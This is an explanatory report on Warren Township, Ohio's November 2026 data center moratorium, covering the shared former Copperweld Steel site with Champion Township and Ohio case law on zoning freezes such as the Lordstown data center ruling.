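# Warren Township, Ohio's six-month data center moratorium

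## The vote of 24 November 2026 and how the township came to it

On Tuesday 24 November 2026, the three trustees of Warren Township, a small community in Trumbull County in northeast Ohio, voted 3-0 to stop taking zoning applications for data centers for six months. Trustee Ed Anthony said the township had received no requests for a data center. The trustees wanted to give the zoning commission, the appointed board that drafts the township's land-use rules, time to decide what those rules should require. Anthony said the trustees can extend the moratorium if six months is too short.

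These terms come from *Warren Township places moratorium on data centers* (2026), an account of the meeting in the Tribune Chronicle, the daily newspaper of the neighboring city of Warren. Trustee Tyler Wilson said the moratorium, or temporary halt, is on any zoning applications relating to data centers. Taken literally, that is broad, because a zoning application can be a request for a zoning certificate (the township's confirmation that a planned building or use fits its rules), a variance (permission to depart from one of the rules), or a change to the zoning map.

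The newspaper did not print the resolution or give its effective date. If the moratorium took effect on the day of the vote, it ends about 24 May 2027. Wilson's summary does not make clear whether the trustees stopped only the intake of new applications or also the review of pending ones, but none are pending, so the difference has had no practical effect so far. The exact wording could still matter. Warren Township's resolution may be as detailed as the one in Howland Township, in the same county. According to the Tribune Chronicle's *Howland OKs data center moratorium* (2026), Howland's trustees halted the acceptance, review and approval of applications, specified the types of permit covered, and allowed themselves a six-month renewal plus a further "reasonable period" if the study needed it.

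Ohio has several Warren Townships, and the one that voted is in Trumbull County. Its vote has no connection with the data center pause in Warren County, in the far southwest of the state. The county's commissioners paused data centers in five townships in September, as the Cincinnati television station WCPO reported in *Warren County data center moratorium remains in place following review*.

### Data centers and megawatts

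A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. From the road, a large one looks much like a warehouse with an electrical substation, cooling equipment and backup generators beside it.

Artificial intelligence has led companies to want more and larger data centers. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which work best close together because they constantly exchange results. Answering users' questions afterward takes more chips, running day and night. The chips draw a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the operator has to remove, often with water. Developers therefore look for large parcels of land with a strong power connection and preferably water nearby.

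Rural and formerly industrial places can offer that combination. In February WYSU (2026), Youngstown's public radio station, called rural Ohio communities a hotspot for large AI data centers and noted that the state exempts their construction materials from sales tax. WYSU (2026) reported that by May Ohio had around 200 data centers, with more on the way, and that people near existing and planned sites were objecting to the centers' land and water use, their effect on utility costs and the number of jobs they bring.

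Developers and regulators usually measure a data center by its power demand in megawatts, or millions of watts. An average American household uses a bit under 11,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which is a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. One megawatt used around the clock matches the average use of roughly 800 homes.

Two cases from southwest Ohio give a sense of the range. In November voters in the city of Trenton approved restrictions on data centers larger than 25 megawatts, as WCPO reported in *Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers*. By the arithmetic above, 25 megawatts is about 20,000 homes. Earlier in the year a San Francisco company proposed a 300-megawatt data center on 300 acres in Pierce Township, near Cincinnati, a project that WCPO described in *Pierce Township Trustees ask zoning commission to look into code changes*. That is about 240,000 homes, more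 than twice as many as all of Trumbull County has. (These conversions set a data center's full capacity against a household's average use, so they flatter the homes somewhat: a data center seldom runs at its maximum, and household demand on a hot afternoon is well above 1.2 kilowatts.)

Allen Freeman, a trustee in Pierce Township, told WCPO that hospitals and banks have used commercial data centers for 50 years or more, and that the township did not want to get rid of those. Freeman wants to keep out hyperscale data centers, the very large kind. Wilson did not make this distinction when describing the Warren Township moratorium. Read literally, the moratorium Wilson described would delay a clinic's server building as well as a campus for training AI models. That may be a deliberate choice for a short pause, or the resolution may contain a definition that Wilson did not mention.

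### The township and its officials

An Ohio township governs land that lies mostly outside cities and villages, using powers granted by state law. Warren Township, where a few thousand people live, is on the western side of the city of Warren, the seat of Trumbull County. The city has its own government and zoning, so the trustees' vote has no effect there. Warren Township's *Departments* page lists a trustee office, a fiscal office and a zoning office in Leavittsburg, an unincorporated community on the Mahoning River.

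The township government is small, with a road department of three full-time workers and one part-timer. At the meeting where they voted on the moratorium, the trustees also approved a new contract for the road workers, leased out space for a cell tower and declared four houses structurally defective.

Three elected trustees govern the township. Warren Township's *Township Trustees* page lists them as Anthony (this year's chairman), Wilson and Ryan Yoho. They hold their regular meeting on the last Tuesday of each month, which in November was the 24th. The Tribune Chronicle quoted no remarks from Yoho on data centers, but the 3-0 vote means Yoho supported the pause.

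Wilson, one of the three people who voted for the moratorium, was also the township's zoning inspector for at least part of 2026. The inspector enforces the zoning rules and handles zoning applications, and would have received any from a data center developer. An undated township staff list, evidently drawn up before Wilson joined the board, shows Wilson as inspector and Kay Anderson as a trustee alongside Anthony and Yoho. By August 2026 Wilson was a trustee and still the inspector, and the township had twelve applicants for the inspector's job.

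The rules themselves are in the zoning resolution, the township's standing code for what people may build in each district and on what conditions. It is separate from the resolution that the trustees passed on 24 November. The zoning commission is responsible for drafting the code. According to Howland Township's *Zoning Commission Meeting* notice, the trustees there appoint the commission's five members, and its main duty is to prepare the zoning resolution and amend it when needed. The commission makes recommendations to the trustees, who decide whether to adopt them. A change to the code's wording is called a text amendment, to distinguish it from a change to the zoning map.

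A moratorium pauses one class of applications while the commission works. It does not change the code, and an official can support one without opposing data centers. Don Dixon, a commissioner in Butler County in southwest Ohio, supported a six-month pause there in June but made clear that he does not oppose data centers in general, according to WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026).

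### From August to November

The township had already planned to review its land-use policy in 2026. The Tribune Chronicle (2025) reported that in October 2025 Wilson, then speaking as zoning inspector, announced a meeting for 15 December to begin work on a new comprehensive plan. A comprehensive plan sets out how a community wants to use its land over the long term, and zoning rules are one way to carry it out. The newspaper's summary of Wilson's announcement did not mention data centers.

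Data centers came up in late August. Darryl Parker, the chairman of the zoning commission, told residents that the commission planned to put a temporary moratorium "on the zoning books", according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Zoning commission to address data centers* (2026). Parker said the township's zoning had nothing on data centers, and that a pause would give the commission time to finish the language it was working on to make them follow the township's rules. Wilson offered to pass on material from the Trumbull Council of Governments, through which local governments in the county cooperate, and from other communities that had already dealt with data centers. The commission planned to work on the wording in September.

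Anthony's account at the time was different. The trustees, he said, had held "no discussion or decision on a moratorium".

The two statements are compatible. The commission wanted a pause but, as an advisory board, could not order one, and the trustees, who could, had not yet discussed it. Parker's wording made the moratorium sound closer than it was. The trustees voted three months later, and until then the township would have had to accept any application it received.

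The trustees' reasons for changing course in the meantime are not fully on record. The most visible development was cooperation with neighboring Champion Township over the former Copperweld Steel property, which straddles their border. In late October the two townships called a joint public meeting for 4 November at Champion's administration building, to discuss what rules each should have in place before a data center developer approached them. Officials from both townships said that none had. In the Tribune Chronicle's *Champion, Warren townships plan meeting on data centers* (2026), Doug Emerine, the chairman of Champion's trustees, said that a data center would end up somewhere in Trumbull County "no matter what". Anthony agreed with Emerine that if one came to either township, it would possibly go on the steel site. He also said that Warren Township's zoning board had been reviewing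 what to put in the code.

The joint meeting scheduled for 4 November seems to have gone ahead. The later report on the moratorium places the vote "weeks after" officials from both townships met with the public about the steel site, which fits a meeting twenty days earlier. However, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *On the record* (2026), Champion's trustees said at a meeting on 3 November that they had "met recently" with Warren Township's trustees about zoning and utilities for the shared property. Either the two boards had already met before the public session, or the newspaper, which published its summary on 12 November, confused two events. The moratorium report doesn't cover what residents said at the public session, so it is hard to tell whether public pressure moved Warren Township's trustees or they had already decided. By the time they voted, Champion had adopted its own three-month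 moratorium.

### What the trustees want the rules to cover

Wilson explained the vote in terms close to Parker's in August: the moratorium gives the zoning board time to review the current zoning and work out what regulations should be in place. Anthony was more specific about content. Any zoning regulations, he said, must address

- residential, agricultural and environmentally sensitive areas;
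- adequate infrastructure;
- traffic and noise impacts;
- public health, safety and welfare.

The list names subjects that the commission still has to turn into rules. It sets no minimum distance between a building and the nearest house, and no limit on cooling fan noise at the property line. It does not include electricity or water by name either, though "infrastructure" could cover both. The omission of water is a little surprising, since Anthony had named the river as one of the steel site's attractions a month earlier.

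The list probably came from a text that Warren Township and Champion were both using, not from Anthony. Three weeks before the vote, Champion's officials had named almost the same subjects in almost the same order when they described the matching requirements they wanted for the steel property. Their list had one more item, economic development. The two summaries do not show whether Warren Township dropped that item on purpose or whether Anthony or the reporter merely left it out.

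One sentence in the November report contradicts the rest of the story. Directly after introducing Parker, who had told residents in August that the code contained nothing on data centers, the Tribune Chronicle wrote, "The current zoning does regulate data center uses." The most plausible explanation is a dropped "not." The commission was still reviewing the matter and making recommendations, which would be odd if it had already written data center rules and the trustees had adopted them. The Tribune Chronicle's *Champion zoning will address data centers* (2026) reported that Champion's zoning board had found the same gap in its own code in October.

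Alternatively, the sentence may be correct as printed. A zoning code can govern a use it never names, for instance by prohibiting whatever it does not list, or by treating a data center as a kind of warehouse or industrial plant. On that reading, Parker meant in August that the code had no provisions written for data centers, and the November sentence meant that its general provisions would apply to them anyway. The text of the zoning resolution would settle this. The question has some importance because a general industrial category might let a developer build a data center under rules that weren't written for data centers.

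Parker said the commission would discuss data centers as a land use, and their impact on the community, at its meeting on 7 December, and would then recommend regulations or text amendments. If the six months began on the day of the vote, the moratorium has 24 weeks left on the date of that meeting.

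## The former Copperweld Steel site on the township line

The land that brought Warren Township and Champion together is a closed steel mill on Mahoning Avenue, where state Routes 82 and 45 meet. It covers about 360 acres. Officials usually say 65% of it is in Warren Township and 35% in Champion. *Progress at Warren Steel; Cleaning Up, Paying Taxes*, an article from about 2022 in Youngstown's Business Journal, lists nearly 221 acres in Warren Township and 143 in Champion, or 61% and 39%.

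### Why officials expect a data center there

In July, Emerine, the chairman of Champion's trustees, told residents that fears of a data center at the site were unfounded because the property was idle and not for sale. At the same meeting, another Champion trustee, Tom Jeffers, relayed the county planning commission's opinion of the site. According to the Tribune Chronicle's *Champion plans rules for data centers* (2026), he said the land was in an industrial zone and was a "prime area for a data center", though not on the market. By late October, Emerine was also naming the site as the most likely place for a data center in Champion.

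The site is large and next to the Mahoning River, and Champion's zoning board expects it to have a lot of electricity available, the Tribune Chronicle reported in October. That is plausible because the mill melted steel in an electric arc furnace, which passes a very heavy current through scrap metal. But the mill closed in January 2016, and the utility would have to determine how much power a new user could get there now.

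Data center developers have already looked at former steel land in Trumbull County. In September, nearly 100 people attended a meeting in the village of McDonald about a possible data center on a former U.S. Steel property. The Tribune Chronicle reported that the developer Oppidan was due to present its possible interest in the site the following week.

Neither township has had a request for a data center, but others have shown interest in the land. Earlier in 2026 Anthony told The Business Journal (2026) that at least two parties had inquired about the site, one local and one from outside Ohio. In March Emerine told Champion's trustees that some companies had shown interest, according to the Tribune Chronicle. Neither official said what the companies wanted the land for. Anthony's October statement that the township had received no inquiries was about data centers, so it is consistent with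 the earlier statements if the interested parties had other plans or did not disclose them. The local party could be Ohio Star Forge, a separate business that operates on the site and had previously expressed interest in buying part of it, but Anthony named no one.

### What stands in the way of a sale

Copperweld Steel became CSC Ltd., which went bankrupt. Warren Steel Holdings bought the plant in 2001, restarted it in 2009 and closed it permanently in January 2016, putting more than 150 people out of work. Warren Steel still owns the land.

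The Ohio Attorney General's 2016 *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* alleged that the company had dismissed its last employees, including those who ran the wastewater plant, and abandoned the site unsecured. The mill held its wastewater in lagoons beside the Mahoning River, and its permit required at least 12 inches between the water and the rim of the main lagoon. Two days after the last employees left, Ohio Environmental Protection Agency inspectors measured a gap of 7.5 inches, which was shrinking. They expected water containing lead, silver, zinc and copper to spill into the river within three to five days. The agency had the electricity restored and got a former employee to run the treatment plant, and by the next day the gap had widened to 15 inches.

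The state and the company settled in August 2021. The Business Journal's *Warren Steel Holdings to Pay $1.1M in Civil Fines* describes a consent order, a settlement that a court can enforce, under which Warren Steel agreed to pay about $1.12 million in penalties and clean up the site without admitting liability. Filings put the cleanup cost at $878,918, most of it for the building that filtered dust from the furnace.

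Five years later the work is unfinished. Anthony said early in 2026 that the owners had done a lot over the previous three years, and in October that the property still had many cleanup issues, according to the Tribune Chronicle. In October 2025 the Ohio EPA asked to intervene in the lawsuit that could lead to a sale, so that the cleanup would be completed and the court would enforce the consent order and a related covenant. The court let it intervene that same month. Environmental covenants in Ohio usually bind later owners and can restrict what they do with the soil or groundwater, so this one could affect a data center developer's plans for the site.

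The lawsuit is a foreclosure, in which a lender asks a court to sell mortgaged property to repay a debt. Optima Acquisitions, a Miami company, filed it on 27 June 2025. According to The Business Journal, Optima says it lent Warren Steel $15 million in August 2014 and was never repaid. With $16.1 million in interest, the claim comes to about $31.1 million. The county auditor values the land and buildings at $1.6 million, roughly a twentieth of the claim.

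None of the defendants answered the complaint, and on 5 February 2026 Judge Sarah Thomas Kovoor entered a default against Warren Steel. The default removed the main obstacle within the suit, but it did not set a sale date. Anthony called it "the next step" and said the township was still a long way from having the property ready.

Mordechai Korf signed the 2014 loan agreement for both the lender, Optima, as its manager, and the borrower, Warren Steel, whose records list him as president. That makes it less surprising that Warren Steel did not fight the suit. A foreclosing lender can usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, so Optima may well end up owning the land rather than being paid for it. Warren Steel borrowed $110.7 million against the plant in 2014, and Optima's loan was only $15 million of that. The other companies that Optima named as defendants look, from their names, like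 scrap dealers, parts suppliers and steel contractors rather than lenders. A buyer's lawyers would need to establish whether anyone still holds a claim for the remaining $95.7 million.

Of the site's obstacles, unpaid property tax has shrunk the most. In about 2022, Warren Steel owed about $726,000 on the parcels in the two townships, including water charges and fees. It was paying this down under an agreement made after the county treasurer began his own foreclosure. By early 2026, the delinquent amount was about $155,000, with another $48,000 due that year. Anthony said the township's main goal was to recover the taxes and then market the site to "a prominent business".

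US authorities have accused Ihor Kolomoisky, a Ukrainian businessman and one of the group that set up Warren Steel, of masterminding the theft of $5.5 billion from PrivatBank, a Ukrainian bank he once co-owned. They allege that more than $600 million of it reached the United States, where his associates bought real estate and factories. PrivatBank made similar claims in a civil suit in Delaware in 2019. According to court documents, about $9 million of the money went to Warren Steel between 2010 and 2013. Kolomoisky also partly controls Optima Acquisitions, according to The Business Journal. Its reports mention no government attempt to seize the Warren land, but a careful buyer would want assurance that none was coming.

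The cleanup estimate and the tax bill are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that a large data center costs to build. A developer would be put off by the time needed to get a clean title from a court that also has to satisfy the Ohio EPA and the county treasurer. Little seems to have changed since February, and in late October Anthony was still listing litigation among the property's problems. An application could still come before a sale, because developers often seek zoning approval with the owner's consent while they hold only an option to buy, and the owner here presumably wants a buyer.

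### One property under two zoning codes

Whoever turns out to own the site, Warren Township's zoning rules apply on one side of the township line and Champion's on the other. If one code were stricter, a developer could put the buildings in the other township.

The Pierce Township proposal came to one megawatt per acre. At that density, Champion's 143 acres would hold about 140 megawatts and Warren Township's 221 acres about 220, both several times the 25-megawatt threshold that Trenton's voters set. The real figures would be lower because lagoons or other businesses occupy some of the land, but either part of the site would still have room for a very large data center.

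The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argues more generally that city and county moratoriums may push data centers into neighboring areas with weaker protections. The institute uses this argument to support statewide or regional moratoriums. The claim is more a prediction about developers' behavior than a measurement of it, but it is more plausible here than in most places. A developer deterred by one township's rules would normally have to find another site with its own power and water, but on the Copperweld land it would only have to move the buildings a few hundred yards.

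Residents of the stricter township would gain little from that. They would still live near the data center, with its noise and traffic, but their trustees would have no say over it, and the property tax on the new buildings would be owed in the other township.

A campus that used both sides of the township line would need approvals from two zoning offices, and the computer halls might come under one code while the substation feeding them came under the other. If the two codes defined a data center differently, the same building could be an ordinary industrial use in one township and a prohibited use in the other. Divided jurisdiction could deter a developer, or leave gaps in oversight if each township assumed the other had dealt with an issue.

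Both sets of trustees have said they want to avoid this by adopting matching rules for the property. The idea is recent; in late October, about a week before Champion's trustees reported talks on it, Emerine was still "not sure what Warren Township officials want to do". Each township would still have to adopt its own rules, and either could amend them later without the other's approval.

Jeffers said in July that Champion should restrict data centers rather than ban them. Warren Township's trustees have listed subjects for regulation but have not said whether they would accept a data center that met the rules, so the two townships may still disagree about whether to allow data centers at all.

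The Tribune Chronicle reported that Champion's zoning commission had data centers on its agenda in April, when the county planning commission was already collecting information. In mid-October the board's vice chairman, Silas Dozier, handed out material from Hubbard Township and the county and said members would now prepare a draft. "We are starting with this tonight, and it will not happen overnight," Dozier said.

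Annexation could also move the township line. Amazon's data center business wanted the city of Trenton to annex about 600 acres from St. Clair and Madison townships for an 18-building campus, which would have taken the land out of township zoning. Trenton backed out, and after Trenton's voters approved their limit, St. Clair's zoning commission approved an amendment to block data centers as a primary land use, according to WCPO. No one has proposed annexing the Copperweld land, but if a city did, the city's rules would eventually replace the ones that Champion and Warren Township are trying to match.

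### Three months in Champion, six in Warren Township

Champion's trustees probably adopted their moratorium between 4 November, the date set for the joint public meeting, and 27 November, when the Tribune Chronicle reported it without giving a start date. On 26 October the Tribune Chronicle had described Champion's officials as still gathering information, and its summary of their regular meeting on 3 November mentions no moratorium.

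They would have needed an extra meeting to do it, because they had moved their regular meetings to the first Tuesday of the month, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Champion trustee thanked for service* (2025). That is no great objection: they met twice in February, the Tribune Chronicle reported, and they may have voted at the joint meeting itself. (The newspaper could also have left a vote on 3 November out of its summary, which would change the dates below by only a day.)

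By this estimate, Champion's moratorium expires between 4 and 27 February 2027, and Warren Township's expires about 24 May. Unless Champion extends its moratorium or finishes its rules first, for roughly 12 to 16 weeks a developer could apply for the Champion part of the site but not for the rest.

The developer would apply under the code as it stood, without data center rules, and Champion's zoning inspector, Gerry Brown, would have to decide whether a data center counted as one of the industrial uses the code allows. If Brown decided that it did and issued a zoning permit, later rules would not affect that permit, because the zoning resolution of Champion Township (2022) exempts permits issued before an amendment takes effect. If Brown refused, the developer could appeal to the township's zoning appeals board or ask for a change in the code. Ohio's law of vested rights, which protects some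 projects from later zoning changes, would determine whether a pending application was also safe from new rules.

The Tribune Chronicle described Champion's moratorium as applying to issuing data center permits, whereas Wilson described Warren Township's as covering applications. If both descriptions are exact, a developer could file an application in Champion during the moratorium and wait for it to end.

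Champion's trustees could close most of the gap between the two townships' end dates by extending their moratorium. If they keep meeting on first Tuesdays, their last regular meeting before it expires is on 2 February 2027. Another three months would move the expiry to between 4 and 27 May, within three weeks of Warren Township's deadline.

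## The legal force of a township freeze

The dates of the two moratoriums matter only if they can be enforced against a developer who applies anyway. In October 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court let Lordstown, a village in the same county, rely on a data center moratorium to stop reviewing a $3.6 billion project. The ruling helps Warren Township, but less than the reaction in Lordstown might suggest, because a township has narrower powers than a village and the Lordstown developer had not yet applied for a permit.

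### An application during the freeze

A developer would apply to the township's zoning inspector for a zoning certificate. If the moratorium works as Wilson described it, the inspector would have to turn the application away regardless of its merits. The developer's options after that would depend partly on how the inspector refused.

The ordinary way to challenge a formal denial is to appeal within 20 days to the township's board of zoning appeals. The trustees appoint the board's five members. The board can overrule an inspector who has misread the rules, but it is not a court and is unlikely to throw out a resolution that the trustees passed. For a developer challenging the moratorium itself, this appeal would mostly be a step toward the Trumbull County Court of Common Pleas, where a judge can reverse a zoning decision that is illegal or unreasonable. Further appeals go to the Eleventh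 District Court of Appeals and then to the Ohio Supreme Court, if the justices agree to take the case.

An informal refusal may leave the developer with nothing to appeal. Court News Ohio's *Zoning Official's Opposition to Reopening Tavern Could Not Trigger Appeal* describes a February 2026 ruling about a closed bar in Hinckley Township. The owners had asked the zoning inspector whether the bar met current zoning requirements, disliked the answer and appealed it. The justices held unanimously that the township had never made an official decision, because the owners had not formally sought permission to reopen and the inspector had taken no formal action to stop them. Ohio Appeals' *When does the zoning appeal clock start in Ohio* (2026) explains that a "decision" under the ruling is a formal conclusion an official reaches after considering the facts and the law while enforcing the zoning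 rules. That includes denying a certificate but not answering an inquiry.

A developer who telephoned Warren Township and heard about the moratorium could not appeal. It is less clear whether a developer could appeal if the inspector returned a completed application unread, because the inspector arguably would not have considered any facts. That developer would want the refusal in writing.

The other main route is a writ of mandamus, a court order compelling an official to perform a legal duty. Ohio courts grant one only if the applicant shows a clear legal right to the official act, a clear duty on the official to perform it, and no adequate remedy by ordinary means. Townships use the last requirement as a defense. In *2025 Ohio 4460* (2025), a township argued that Armstrong, which had sued over a revocation, should have appealed to the board of zoning appeals or asked a court to declare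 its rights. A data center developer could expect the same argument from Warren Township, and could avoid it by asking the common pleas court for such a declaration instead.

The Lordstown developer sued on 12 November 2025 and lost on 20 October 2026, a little over eleven months later. The case took that long even though the Supreme Court of Ohio gave the village four days to respond and ruled out any extension, according to its *Case Announcements* (2025) for 17 November. A developer may also sue more than once. In September 2026 the court let the developers of a Sheetz service station bring a second lawsuit against the city of Centerville for thwarting their plans, according to its *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026).

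A six-month freeze will usually end before a contested lawsuit does. By the time a court ruled on an application filed this winter, Warren Township would probably have data center rules, and the developer and the township would be disputing whether those rules applied to the application.

### Vested rights

A freeze's legal force against a project depends on when the developer's rights vest, meaning when the law begins to protect a claim to have the project judged under the existing rules. In many American states, this happens only after an owner has obtained a permit and spent substantial money relying on it. Ohio protects owners earlier, from the date they file the application, under *Gibson v. Oberlin*, a 1960 Ohio Supreme Court decision about a permit for an apartment building. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2013) restated the rule for zoning, saying that an owner's right to the existing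 zoning classification vests when the owner applies for a zoning permit.

The same appeals court repeated a second principle that favors developers. Because zoning takes away uses of land that an owner would otherwise have, courts ordinarily read zoning restrictions in the owner's favor and do not add limits that the text does not clearly state.

Together, these two rules explain why a township with no data center regulations might stop taking applications before anyone has applied. If a developer had filed a complete application for the Copperweld site on 23 November, the day before the vote, it could have insisted on the code as it stood, which had no provisions for data centers. A court would probably have resolved doubts about the code's general industrial categories against the township. Any noise limit or setback that the trustees adopted in the spring would not have applied to that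 project. For an application filed on 25 November, the moratorium applies, and if it is valid, the existing code no longer entitles anyone to a certificate for a data center.

The township gives up very little by acting this early. If it had waited for an application, it would have had to argue that the moratorium applied retroactively. Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, may have faced this problem. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Central Ohio Township Places Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) reported that Jerome's trustees halted the "receipt, processing, issuance or approval" of applications for data center zoning certificates in 2025. Yet WYSU, citing the Columbus Dispatch, reported that the township approved data center permits after the moratorium was in place. Those permits may have been for applications filed before the vote, but WYSU did not give the reason.

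A freeze is harder still to impose once a company has spent money. In Sprigg Township, in Adams County, Amazon was already working on a data center when voters approved township zoning on 3 November 2026. At the trustees' first meeting afterward, residents presented a one-year moratorium they had drafted and asked the trustees to vote on it immediately. According to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026), a representative of the county prosecutor's office read out a letter in which Amazon's lawyers cited the company's contracts and the significant investments it had already made. The trustees took no action.

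Warren Township's moratorium could matter less if the township's code prohibits every unlisted use and a data center fits none of the listed ones. In that case, even the developer who filed on 23 November would have had no right to a certificate and would have needed a variance or a zoning change, which the township could have refused. The moratorium would then mainly save the township from having to argue about which category a data center belongs in.

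### Bristolville 25 Developer v. Lordstown

Bristolville 25 Developer, a Columbus company, bought land in an industrial zone of Lordstown in February 2025. It planned four three-story data centers with supporting structures. The Business Journal's *Developers petition Ohio Supreme Court in Lordstown data center project* values the project at $3.6 billion.

Lordstown requires a developer to complete a four-step site plan review before applying for a zoning permit, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026), the court's own account of the case. The developer shares its plans with the village engineer and other officials. The two sides then work through details such as utilities, stormwater and safety, and the officials list in writing anything deficient or missing. A final plan goes to the village's planning and zoning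 commission. The developer can apply for a permit only after the commission approves the plan, and cannot build until it has the permit.

Bristolville delivered a draft site plan on 20 October 2025 and emailed a copy to the village solicitor, Matthew Ries. WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer's legal action in Ohio Supreme Court* reports that the village later admitted in its answer that illness had closed the zoning office that day and the next. Kellie Bordner, the planning and zoning administrator, nevertheless replied on 21 October that a ban on data centers had already had its second reading before the village council and that the office could not proceed until the council decided. Bristolville responded that village law still permitted data centers and asked the office to go ahead.

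On 3 November the council voted 6-0 for the ban, effective 3 December. The ban barred officials from issuing a zoning permit, building permit or certificate of occupancy for any data center except those already existing or under construction. Bordner then sent Bristolville's draft to the village engineer after all. Ries told the company that the review was proceeding but the new ban would probably prohibit the project.

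#### The two sides' arguments

Bristolville and BHGH Properties, the company that had sold it the land, filed directly with the Ohio Supreme Court on 12 November. They asked for a peremptory writ of mandamus, which a court issues without a full hearing when the right to it is plain. They wanted the court to order the village to accept the plan, review it and act on it through every stage of the process, but they did not ask the justices to approve the data center.

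They mainly argued that Lordstown had to judge the plan under the law in force on the day they submitted it, when the village's zoning did not prohibit data centers. They relied on *Gibson* and the older *State ex rel. Fairmount Center Co. v. Arnold* (1941). In *Fairmount*, an owner's permit for a commercial building expired before construction began, and the city council then passed an emergency ordinance against the building. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to issue a permit because the council had not followed its established process for changing the zoning and the owner would have qualified for a second permit without the ordinance.

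According to WFMJ's *Lordstown*, Ries first answered for the village that the office was "not refusing to proceed with site plan review" and that the company's conceptual plan had numerous issues that kept officials from moving forward. That was a little hard to reconcile with Bordner's email of 21 October. Ries later argued more broadly that a developer has no legally protected interest until its plan has gone through the planning commission, which was closer to what the court decided.

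The village asked the justices to dismiss the suit. On 24 December they declined, but they removed Ries as a defendant (Litowitz, 2025, *AI developer's zoning suit to move ahead*). The decision was a win for Bristolville, as its lawyer said, but only in that the court would hear the case.

#### The ban or the moratorium

By then the council was changing the law again. It repealed the ban and in January 2026 put a six-month moratorium in its place, with an expiry date of 4 July. The new ordinance stopped the village from issuing data center permits and from receiving or processing applications for them. The village then suspended its review of Bristolville's plan. (The council has since extended the moratorium through the end of 2026.)

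News reports differ on whether Bristolville filed its plan just before the ban or just before the moratorium. Beck (2026), in *Ohio Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan*, wrote that the company filed days before the council enacted a ban. Court News Ohio wrote that it filed days before the village imposed a moratorium. The dates support Beck. The company filed 14 days before the vote for the ban and about eleven weeks before the moratorium, assuming the moratorium began on 5 January, 180 days before its expiry date.

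Legally, however, the court relied on the moratorium. It reasoned that Lordstown had no duty to act on the plan "unless the moratorium is unenforceable as to Bristolville's submission." This was because Bristolville had sued for mandamus, which enforces a duty that an official has now, and when the justices ruled, the ban was gone and the moratorium was in force. Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026) therefore seems mistaken in attributing the outcome to the ban, although it usefully quotes the wording of both ordinances from court documents.

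The date of the repeal is also uncertain. Court News Ohio puts both the repeal and the moratorium in January. Litowitz, writing in December, dated the repeal to 1 December, two days before the ban was due to take effect. Both could be right if the council voted on 1 December and the repeal had the same 30-day delay as the ban. Either way, the ban was in force for a few weeks at most, and may never have taken effect.

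#### The ruling and its limits

The justices ruled unanimously for the village in an unsigned opinion on 20 October 2026, exactly a year after Bristolville delivered its plan. They held that the company had misapplied both precedents. *Gibson* protects an owner who has filed a permit application, and Bristolville had only started the review that a developer must finish before applying. It therefore had no vested right to the earlier rules, so the moratorium applied and the village could stop the review.

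Lordstown changed its law twice after receiving the plan, once while the suit was before the court, and the second change decided the case. A developer still in preliminary review bears the risk that the council will change the law before the review ends, and officials control much of its pace.

The court said, however, that Bristolville's arguments might have created a duty to act if the company had completed every step required to apply for a permit. A developer with an approved site plan and a filed application would have a much stronger case against a later moratorium.

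Lordstown was protected by the length of its process. If Warren Township's code requires no review before the application, a developer could submit a completed form to the inspector and be in the same position as the applicant in *Gibson* on the first day. The township would then have to defend the moratorium itself, which Lordstown did not have to do in any depth, as far as Court News Ohio's account shows. Bristolville argued that the moratorium could not apply to its plan, but it does not seem to have argued that a village may not adopt one.

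Ries has read the decision more broadly, saying in the Tribune Chronicle's *Lordstown officials discuss Supreme Court ruling on data center* (2026) that it "recognizes that municipalities can authorize moratoriums" while they study new land uses and write rules for them. The decision does assume this, since an invalid moratorium could not have excused the village. But an undisputed assumption is weaker authority than a holding, and another developer could still contest it. Lordstown's mayor, Jackie Woodward, first told The Vindicator, in *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center* (2026), that the ruling set a precedent for other communities. In November she said, more cautiously, that it covered one case and did not mean Lordstown would never have a data center.

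#### The suit against Commercial Point

In June 2026, K-Nova II, a data center developer, also asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a peremptory writ, over an 18-month moratorium in Commercial Point, a village south of Columbus. According to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*, K-Nova wants the village administration and council to process its major site plan application immediately and vote on it.

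The Supreme Court of Ohio's daily announcements from 11 August to 29 October 2026 list no order or ruling in the case. The case was therefore still pending at the end of October, unless it ended before 11 August.

K-Nova's chances probably depend on how Commercial Point's code treats a major site plan application. If it is another step before the permit application, K-Nova seems very likely to lose under the Lordstown decision. If it is the permit application itself, K-Nova can argue that it did what Bristolville failed to do, and the justices would have to address the question they left open. Whatever they decide, the case is unlikely to settle what a township may do, because Commercial Point is also a village.

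### Whether the ruling covers a township

Woodward and Ries both called the Lordstown decision a victory for "municipalities," a term that in Ohio law covers cities and villages but not townships.

The difference comes from the state constitution, which gives municipalities home rule, a general power to govern themselves and adopt local regulations that do not conflict with state law. A village council can draw on that power to pause data centers, but township trustees need a statute that authorizes a pause, because townships have only the zoning authority that statutes give them. In an opinion on a township zoning resolution, the Ohio Attorney General (2003) quoted an earlier opinion stating that townships have "no inherent or constitutionally-granted police power to enact zoning legislation."

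That authority is in chapter 519 of the Ohio Revised Code, mainly in section 519.02. *Township Zoning in Ohio*, by the law firm Johnson and Johnson, lists what townships may regulate: the location, height and size of buildings, how much of a lot they cover, how far back they stand, population density, and the use of buildings and land for purposes such as trade, industry and housing. The list does not mention suspending applications.

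Chapter 504 lets some townships adopt limited home rule, a wider set of powers that they may use as long as they do not conflict with the state's general laws. Warren Township probably has not adopted it. The Ohio Attorney General's *Opinion No. 2015-031* (2015), on the powers of limited home rule townships, answered a question from the law director of Miami Township, near Dayton. Such townships have a law director, but Warren Township's list of departments does not include one. This is only weak evidence, and the trustees' minutes would show whether the township has adopted limited home rule. Limited home rule would strengthen the township's case but would not put it on the same footing as Lordstown, because the legislature grants the power and can limit it.

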